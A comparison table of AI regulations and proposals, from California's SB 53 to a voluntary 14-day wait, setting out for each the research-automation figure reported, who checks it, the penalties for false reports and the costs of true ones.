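| Rule | Figure on research automation | Who checks (p and q) | Cost of a false report (F) | What a true report can cost (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | None | No routine check; the Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million per violation | Steps in the developer's own framework |
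| New York and Illinois, enacted | Probably none | State officials | In New York, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Probably much as in California |
| EU AI Act, in force | None | The European Commission, with power to demand documents and test models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Orders to reduce a risk or withdraw a model |
| August 2026 blueprint, proposed | Compute share of autonomous work; share of output that people check | Government examiners, later with private verifiers | Penalties for knowing falsehood, with no stated amount | Framework safeguards, a possible halt and tighter reporting |
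| 60- to 90-day wait, proposed | Whether a new model is significantly more capable | Evaluators inside the company | Depends on the law | $51 million to $77 million per model at $6 million a week |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, voluntary | The company's own judgement that a model advances the frontier | Mainly the company | Reputation | $12 million per model at $6 million a week |
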